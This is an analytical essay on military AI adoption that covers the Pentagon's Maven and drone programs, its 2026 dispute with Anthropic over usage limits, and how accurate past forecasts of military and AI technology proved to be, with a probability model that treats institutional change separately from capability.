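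Replicator's own results can't justify an increase of that size. Fear of China and the expectation of better drones explain most of it. The request also drew on a capability that others had shown to work, since cheap drones had by then destroyed a great deal of equipment in Ukraine. But humans piloted most of those drones, and the harder claim, that large groups of drones can operate with little human control, remains unproven in war.

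### Strategy, offices and money

The Pentagon has repeatedly reorganized its AI work. It opened the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2018 and merged it into the Chief Digital and AI Office in 2022. That year officials split responsibility for Maven between the new office and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite images. In 2025 the AI office came under the Pentagon's head of research, Emil Michael.

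Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth issued a new AI strategy in January 2026. He called for an "AI-first" force and wanted the newest commercial models in military use within 30 days of their public release. He also argued that moving too slowly was a greater risk than using imperfectly aligned AI, meaning AI that does not reliably do what its makers intend. As a hedge, this argument supports spending money early, but it is a less convincing reason to skip tests, because tests also show whether a system would be useful against a rival.

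Working software explains more of Maven's own growth. In 2024 Palantir won a contract worth up to $480 million, and a year later the Pentagon raised the limit to $1.3 billion because commanders wanted the software sooner than officials had planned. By March 2026 every regional command was using it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg's memorandum making Maven a permanent program is dated March 9, nine days after the attack on Iran began. The war may have helped his case, but most of the demand for Maven predated it.

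Feinberg also promised that the system would give forces the tools to "detect, deter, and dominate our adversaries in all domains", according to *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* (2026), a Reuters report in Free Malaysia Today. He moved all oversight of Maven to the AI office, gave future contracting to the Army, and asked Michael to consider housing Maven permanently in a new office for Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the plan to connect sensors and weapons across the services.

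Counts of Maven's users appear inconsistent. Palantir says the number has doubled every six months for more than two years. It reportedly passed 20,000 in May 2025, and CSIS infers that it was about 80,000 a year later. The same growth rate implies about 10,000 users in late 2024, but Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, told a congressional committee that year that Maven already had "tens of thousands". He may have been including other Maven tools. The number of accounts measures adoption, which can grow even if the software doesn't improve decisions.

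NATO bought its own version of Maven in March 2025, six months after setting out its requirements, which is very fast for the alliance. The Iran war was still almost a year away, so NATO was relying on exercises, smaller operations and American recommendations. The software worked by then, but allied officers had reason to buy it even if it wasn't the best product, because they expect to fight alongside Americans who use it. The purchase resembles earlier decisions to adopt Link 16, and it ties NATO's headquarters to an American supplier.

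### A supplier with conditions

AI suppliers can attach terms to a model and change the model later, whereas a company that makes bombs has little say over their use after delivery. This control led to a conflict between the Pentagon and Anthropic in early 2026.

Anthropic signed a contract with the Pentagon in July 2025 worth up to $200 million. Its terms barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons. When they renegotiated, the Pentagon wanted to remove those limits and allow "any lawful use", the wording that Hegseth's January strategy had called for in AI contracts generally.

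Relations between Anthropic and the Pentagon worsened after American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, reportedly using Claude. Semafor's *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* traces the rift to a routine meeting where an Anthropic official discussed the raid with a Palantir executive. Michael later alleged that Anthropic was asking whether its models had been used in the mission. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with Palantir or other partners outside routine technical conversations, according to Fortune (2026).

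Anthropic refused to drop the limits. The Pentagon then declared the company a "supply chain risk", which requires defense contractors to remove Claude from their work for the Pentagon. President Trump also told all federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. In its lawsuit, Anthropic cited reports that the military had used the same tools in an attack on Iran within hours of these measures.

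The Pentagon argues that elected governments, not companies, should decide which lawful operations the armed forces carry out, and that commanders can't plan around a tool that its maker might restrict in the middle of a war. Anthropic's supporters answer that the government had accepted the limits in 2025 and could have bought from someone else. In their view, the government should not use a label meant for security threats to punish a supplier for refusing new terms.

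The Pentagon used two separate legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which have so far ruled differently. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. On September 25 the appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had sufficient grounds to consider Claude's continued presence in its systems a security risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

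On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company objects that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motive. The trade association CCIA had made a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), warning of more uncertainty for every contractor.

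The petition still appeared undecided on November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. Three reversals are weak grounds for a forecast without a count of the similar petitions the court turned down.

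Whatever the court decides, the dispute has already changed how the Pentagon buys AI. Michael said the department had depended on a single AI vendor and would never do so again. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to provide their models on classified networks. Capability drove this change, since officials would hardly have worried about losing a useless model. Expectations also mattered, because much of the argument was about who would control uses that neither side was then proposing. Pentagon officials said they had no interest in mass surveillance or in weapons without human involvement.

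### Daniels's judgment, four years later

Owen Daniels published his assessment of military AI in December 2022, three weeks after the release of ChatGPT. Using Marshall's theory of military revolutions, he looked for progress in technology, military systems, operations and organization. He found rapid though uneven technical advances and some new systems, but wrote that AI had "done little to spark either operational innovation or organizational adaptation" in the United States or China. He thought it unlikely to reshape warfare soon.

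The technology and the systems have since advanced much faster than he expected. Joint All-Domain Command and Control, which he called comparatively nascent, now has Maven in daily use. His judgment on organization is also out of date, at least for headquarters. A 20-person targeting cell is a new way to organize a staff, and the AI office and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group have money and authority that no AI organization had in 2022.

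Daniels was closer to right about operations. He allowed that within a decade or so AI might strengthen the existing methods of finding and striking targets without overturning them, which is a fair description of what happened in Iran. Maven sped up a kind of air campaign that American forces had fought since 1991, with the same ships, squadrons and missiles. King argued similarly in 2023 that AI would serve mainly as a form of military intelligence and would not radically transform combat. He also doubted that algorithms could make command decisions. People still make those decisions, but software now generates and ranks some of the options, so intelligence and command are less clearly separated than they were.

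Daniels suggested several signs that would show a revolution was getting closer, including new doctrine that built AI into training and planning. Another was a dependable way to test AI systems at scale, backed by documented arguments that they were safe to use. The Pentagon has moved the other way on testing. In May 2025, Hegseth cut the staff of its operational test office by about half, ten months before Feinberg made Maven a permanent program.

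## Forecasting institutional change separately from capability

In 2022 Owen Daniels expected too little both from military AI and from the organizations that would form around it. These were separate forecasts, and in several of the weapons cases low expectations would have been right about the technology but wrong about the organizations. In 1984, for example, someone could have correctly predicted that missile defense would not make nuclear weapons obsolete, but wrongly concluded that it would change little. Four decades later, the agency responsible for missile defense was spending about $10 billion a year.

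### The argument from weapons to AI

The argument for applying the weapons cases to AI has three premises:

1. Institutions act on what they expect a technology to do, sometimes years before anyone knows whether it works.
2. The commitments they make are hard to reverse.
3. AI resembles the weapons in both respects.

If these are true, a forecast that some AI capability will fall short does not imply that its effect on institutions will be small.

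The Pentagon of the 1990s seems to show institutions acting on expectations. According to *The Unfinished Revolution in Military Affairs*, in Issues in Science and Technology, its leaders soon accepted that a military revolution was under way and that the forces would have to transform themselves. But most of the changes that lasted came from bombs that already worked, which is the best objection to the premise that institutions act on expectations. Businesses are showing similar caution about AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that adoption is growing rapidly but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Leaders often talk about an expected change long before anyone acts on it. It is safer to claim only that some institutions act early, especially when they fear being late more than they fear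 wasting money.

Commitments are not always hard to reverse. The US government canceled its nuclear-powered bomber program, and the Office of Force Transformation lasted five years. Private investors, who pay for most AI, can change their minds faster than Congress. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate what would happen if the data center boom ended and the related stock market gains disappeared. He found that growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter point lower in the second, far too small a drop to cause a recession.

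Individual companies might find it much harder to withdraw. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) describes a projection that the buildout will cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, and Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) warns that companies are increasingly borrowing for it in ways that hide the risk. These companies must repay their lenders even if the data centers earn too little. But a debt doesn't oblige anyone to keep using AI, so this premise is stronger for government agencies than for private investment.

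Unlike the weapons, AI has thousands of uses and has often done better than forecasters expected. If it keeps doing so, institutions will change mainly because it works, and the weapons cases will be little help in forecasting those changes.

### A worked probability

Let C mean that the full promised capability arrives on time, and let I be a named institutional change, such as a new agency that still has a budget after five years. The probability of the change is

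P(I) = P(C)P(I|C) + (1 − P(C))P(I|not C)

where P(I|C) is the chance of the change if the capability arrives, and P(I|not C) is the chance if it does not.

Suppose a forecaster thinks a capability has a 30 percent chance of arriving, and that the institution has a 90 percent chance of changing if it arrives and a 60 percent chance if it doesn't. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real program. The overall probability of institutional change is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.27 + 0.42 = 0.69, and the most likely outcome is that the technology falls short and the institution changes anyway. If the institution had only a 10 percent chance of changing without the capability, the overall probability would fall to 0.27 + 0.07 = 0.34.

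The table repeats the calculation for other values of P(C), keeping P(I|C) at 0.9.

| Chance of the full capability | P(I) if P(I\|not C) is 0.6 | P(I) if P(I\|not C) is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| 0.6 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.82 |

Raising the estimate for the technology from 10 to 90 percent moves the forecast by only 24 points in the middle column, compared with 64 in the right-hand column. Two people who disagree about AI's effect on an institution may therefore be arguing about the technology when they actually disagree about what the institution would do after a disappointment. That question hardly matters in the bottom row, where a disappointment is very unlikely.

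P(I|not C) can plausibly be as high as 0.6, because "not C" includes everything from a useless device to one that narrowly misses its target. Suppose 60 percent of shortfalls leave a useful partial capability, and the institution changes in 80 percent of those cases. The rest leave nothing useful, and the institution changes in 30 percent of them. The average is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60. The weapons cases can't be used to estimate the real value, since historians remember them because they mattered.

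The United States decided to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty before anyone knew how well its interceptors would work, so their later performance couldn't affect the decision. When a decision comes before the results, the probability of institutional change should be about the same whether or not the technology turns out to work, and a forecaster should study what officials believe. Results can have more effect on whether a program survives ten years later, because there has been time to respond to them.

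### Five questions in place of one claim

"AI-controlled drone swarms will transform the American military" is a typical vague claim. It has no date, and two people could look at the same armed forces in 2031 and disagree about whether they had been transformed. A forecaster can replace it with narrower questions:

| Subject | Question | Deadline | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Will one operator direct at least 100 armed drones in a test attack under jamming? | End of 2028 | A public report by GAO or the Pentagon's test office |
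| Official belief | Will a joint doctrine manual tell commanders to plan on having such swarms? | End of 2028 | The text of the manual |
| Money committed | Will Congress give the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group at least $10 billion through the regular defense budget for fiscal 2028? | September 30, 2028 | The spending law and its published tables |
| Rival response | Will China have fielded a weapon designed mainly to defeat drone swarms? | End of 2029 | The Pentagon's latest report to Congress on China's forces |
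| Survival after five years | Will the Group, or a successor with the same mission, have a yearly budget of at least $1 billion? | End of 2031 | The latest spending law and its published tables |

The capability question is whether a technology will be demonstrated, because a demonstration is easier to judge than usefulness in war. Kott and Perconti (2018) recommend this approach in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They found that experts could usually agree on whether a technology had reached a given stage of readiness. A technology's impact or adoption also depends on politics and on whether a war breaks out.

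Secrecy is the main problem with the capability question. The Pentagon may run the test and publish nothing, especially now that its test office has about half its former staff. The rules should allow a third answer, "no public evidence", so that a lack of published results doesn't count as failure.

Forecasters have to define what counts as a successor before they answer the survival question. The missile defense agency has had three names since 1984, and a forecaster who hadn't said whether a renamed office counts could claim to have been right either way. The budget threshold excludes offices that still exist but have no program.

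The rival-response question covers whether a response exists, but not what caused it. China has seen what drones did in Ukraine and might build such a weapon whatever the Americans do. The Pentagon also has some incentive to describe Chinese progress as impressive, so a second source would help.

Forecasters should also estimate P(I|not C), which people usually leave out. This is the probability that the Group will still have its $1 billion in 2031 if the capability test fails or never happens.

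Some claims can't be made precise in this way. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that much of the effort that goes into predicting AI is misdirected because there is no way to tell whether the predictions came true. It says people might not know whether "AGI", or artificial general intelligence, had been built, even afterward. This is a good objection to asking when AGI will arrive, but it doesn't apply to a question that a budget law can answer.

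### How forecasts of military technology scored

Kott and Perconti also produced one of the few sets of long-range military forecasts scored for accuracy. They collected 81 statements, published between 1991 and 2000, about what technology would exist by 2020. One source was a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists scored the statements from 0 (entirely false) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76.

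Forecasts about information technology did much better than forecasts about physical effects. Statements about sensors, command systems, and cyber and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. An earlier study of forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000 found a similar gap, with about 80 percent correct for computers and communications and less than half for everything else. The study attributed this to computers already improving along steady trends that a forecaster could extend. AI has also had similar trends, although they have recently been accelerating.

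The scoring was generous. A technology counted as available if anyone in a technologically advanced country had tested a complete system, offered it for sale or used it experimentally. A weapon could pass even if, like the Airborne Laser, no commander had a sensible use for it. The researchers also removed the forecasters' caveats and could not penalize them for technologies that nobody had predicted. In a stricter 2013 study, Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened close to the predicted date. A technology forecast for 20 years ahead, for example, had to arrive between year 14 and year 26. Only 14 percent of forecasts looking 11 or more years ahead succeeded.

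An average score can also hide disagreement among forecasts. The list includes one forecast that laser weapons would not be available on aircraft or ground vehicles by 2020 and another that combat aircraft would carry lasers able to destroy other aircraft. Two forecasts about electromagnetic guns conflict in a similar way. At most one forecast in each pair could be right, which helps explain why forecasts about weapons fired directly at visible targets had the lowest score, 0.50.

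Some of the 81 statements came from Michael O'Hanlon, a defense analyst at the Brookings Institution who had doubted the talk of a revolution. *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020* (O'Hanlon, 2018) reviews his forecasts from 2000. In a companion paper, O'Hanlon (2018) judged them mostly correct and found that, apart from robotics, none of the other 26 areas of technology he followed had undergone revolutionary change. He was assessing his own work, but his result fits with Kott and Perconti's, in that many of the predicted devices appeared but did not add up to a revolution.

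Forecasts about war itself have a worse reputation. In 2000 the Pentagon published *Joint Vision 2020*, its plan for staying militarily supreme. Twenty years later, The American Conservative's *Grading the Pentagon’s Joint Vision 2020* called it "naive, shortsighted, and self-indulgent". That essay is hostile and doesn't formally score the plan, and Kott and Perconti thought some forecasts about the conduct of war had been very good. They left forecasts of that kind out of their study, so nobody has compared the two kinds by the same rules.

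### How AI forecasts scored

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, and found that most forecasters had expected too little progress. The public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

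| Subject | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
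| Solving a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic than most about both tests in the table, so the average forecast was even further off. But these misses aren't independent. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 many forecasters, including Todd, thought it might slow again. It didn't, so one misjudgment about the trend made many forecasts wrong. The record is strong evidence that forecasters expected too little in this period, but weaker evidence that they always will.

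A few people expected AI to progress faster than it did. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI automating AI research and reaching superintelligence within about three years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and they raised that figure to about 75 percent in July 2026. The scenario was still closer than most forecasts, and it underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

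The track record of AI forecasts depends heavily on which claims are counted. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website, tracks the loudest public predictions. By August, only one of the five it had settled had come true, the prediction of a gold medal in the International Mathematical Olympiad. The failures included predictions that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and that radiologists would become obsolete. People remember loud claims for being extreme, so five of them can't establish how accurate AI forecasts are in general.

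The radiology forecast was wrong mainly about consequences. In *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), a Chinese business news report, the economist Ilian Mihov points out that AI can now read X-rays and other scans, yet hospitals want more radiologists. With AI's help, each doctor can handle many more images and so is worth more.

Skeptics have made similar mistakes in the other direction. In 1998 the economist Paul Krugman attacked Metcalfe's law, a rule about the value of networks that supporters of network-centric warfare also used. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, recalls Krugman's argument that most people have nothing to say to each other and his prediction that by about 2005 the internet's economic effect would look no greater than the fax machine's. The law does overstate the value of most links, but Krugman was badly wrong about the internet. In November 2024 the AI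 critic Ed Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company". Luu, in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, reports that Meta's revenue rose by 22 percent the next year.

Forecasters did better on the economy than on the technology. Todd notes that most of them expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, showed the opposite pattern in a 2021 essay about what 2026 would look like. According to the guide to AI as normal technology, his predictions about the technology were eerily accurate, but he conceded that those about its social effects had mostly been wrong, even in direction. In both cases, accuracy about the technology was a poor guide to accuracy about its effects.

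### Are the weapons evidence that AI is oversold?

The failures of earlier military technologies are not evidence that AI is oversold. A fact is evidence for a claim only if the fact would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. The sensors in Laos missed North Vietnam's tanks in 1972, and they would have missed them whether or not AI companies exaggerate today. Under Bayes' rule, their failure therefore multiplies the odds that AI is oversold by 1, leaving the odds unchanged.

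The weapons were chosen because they had disappointed, so counting disappointments among them can't show how often promises fail. A large, fair sample of past technologies might show this. Kott and Perconti's 81 forecasts are closer to a fair sample, and most of them came true.

The incentives behind overselling partly carry over to AI. AI companies compete for capital much as military programs compete for budgets, which is a reason to discount their claims. Todd's record suggests that the discount should be small. He found that when company leaders promised something within six months, assuming it would take six to 18 months would have worked well. This correction to the date is far smaller than the gap between Reagan's promised shield and 44 interceptors.

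### How AI differs from the weapons

Carollo and colleagues describe AI as having the three marks of a general-purpose technology: it spreads widely, leads to further inventions, and keeps improving. If AI fails in one use, people can go on using it in others, whereas an interceptor that can't tell a warhead from a balloon has no other use. A shortfall in AI is therefore likely to be local. Having many uses also makes broad claims about AI hard to refute, because a supporter can always point to one that is going well.

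More than a billion people use AI, and they can find many of its faults within days. By contrast, the Missile Defense Agency has tested its homeland interceptors 20 times since 1999. Paying customers are another check on AI that the weapons lacked, but an imperfect one, because people also pay for things that don't help them. Enemies also have a strong incentive to make weapons fail. Most civilian users of AI face no such opponent, though soldiers who use it will.

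The money also differs in scale and source. Furman puts spending on American data centers and the equipment inside them at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP. No weapon in these cases came near that share of the economy. Private investors want a return and can withdraw their money, while a contractor can survive for decades on the support of a few congressional committees.

Like the weapons programs, though, the data center boom has already shifted investment on a huge scale, while its benefits to the wider economy are still hard to find. Furman estimates that the construction has raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because most of the equipment is imported, or by 0.6 percent counting the stock market boom that came with it. Other private investment fell from 16.8 to 16.1 percent of GDP. He calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". Carollo and colleagues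 also think that the effect on productivity has been small so far and that the recent improvement probably has older causes.

This spending is only partly a bet on a promise, because companies are building for customers they already have as well as those they expect to have later. Small productivity gains don't show that AI doesn't work, either. In the July report on his views, Furman said that perhaps one firm in ten had learned to use AI well and was gaining a great deal. Others, he said, had become temporarily less productive because they were paying people to find out how to use it, and most had not adopted it on any scale. He expected American productivity growth to rise from 1.5 percent a year to about 2.5 percent, far below the 10 percent that some in Silicon Valley hope for.

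### Does adoption lag behind capability?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted this kind of delay in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its largest effects to take decades. They argue that a technology has to pass through several stages, each with its own speed limit. Narayanan uses software as an example in a set of slides for the World Bank, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*. Researchers invent large language models, companies build them into code editors, and individuals begin making simple apps. Only later do people and organizations adapt, perhaps until everyone has software made for them personally.

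Their evidence, which AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes at length before disputing it, comes largely from decisions in which mistakes can do serious harm. They examined about 50 uses of software to predict people's behavior, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and found that most relied on statistical methods decades old. One newer tool for detecting sepsis had looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. They also note that 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that this use took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

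In their later guide, Narayanan and Kapoor insist that AI's effects will come slowly even if capabilities advance rapidly, and that a breakthrough tomorrow should not make anyone doubt their view. Only evidence about adoption and its effects can show whether they are right, since the records of AI forecasts don't refute their view and a disappointing new model wouldn't support it.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replies that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, so cautious hospitals are a poor guide to it. A sepsis tool needs a contract, installation and training, while a doctor can simply open a chatbot. The group cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. This is convincing about individual use. But a doctor can consult a chatbot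 every day in a hospital whose staffing, liability rules and number of beds stay the same, and Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind the slower change in institutions.

The two sides disagree more deeply about what happens if AI learns to improve itself. In its 2025 reply, the AI Futures Project expected this within two to ten years and thought the resulting systems could overcome most obstacles, including slow bureaucracies. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a better design can't remove obstacles outside the system. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give medicine as an example in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They also report that expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers that leading AI agents had written.

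Members of both camps signed a joint statement in November 2025, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until it could do virtually everything the best humans can, and that it would not be normal if it reached that point within a decade. They also expected the world in early 2029 to look much as it did when they wrote, with AI still unable to discover new science independently. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics, so both camps had been too cautious, at least about that field.

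Kapoor and colleagues now call advanced AI transformative, but still expect human and organizational change to set the pace. The economic evidence so far supports them on the benefits of using AI. But a government can create an office, sign a contract or order a hedge before anyone has used the technology much. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the Pentagon signs large contracts with the leading AI companies in late 2026. The Pentagon actually signed such contracts in July 2025, for up to $800 million in all. It did so more than a year earlier than in the scenario, even though the scenario overestimated how fast the technology would advance.
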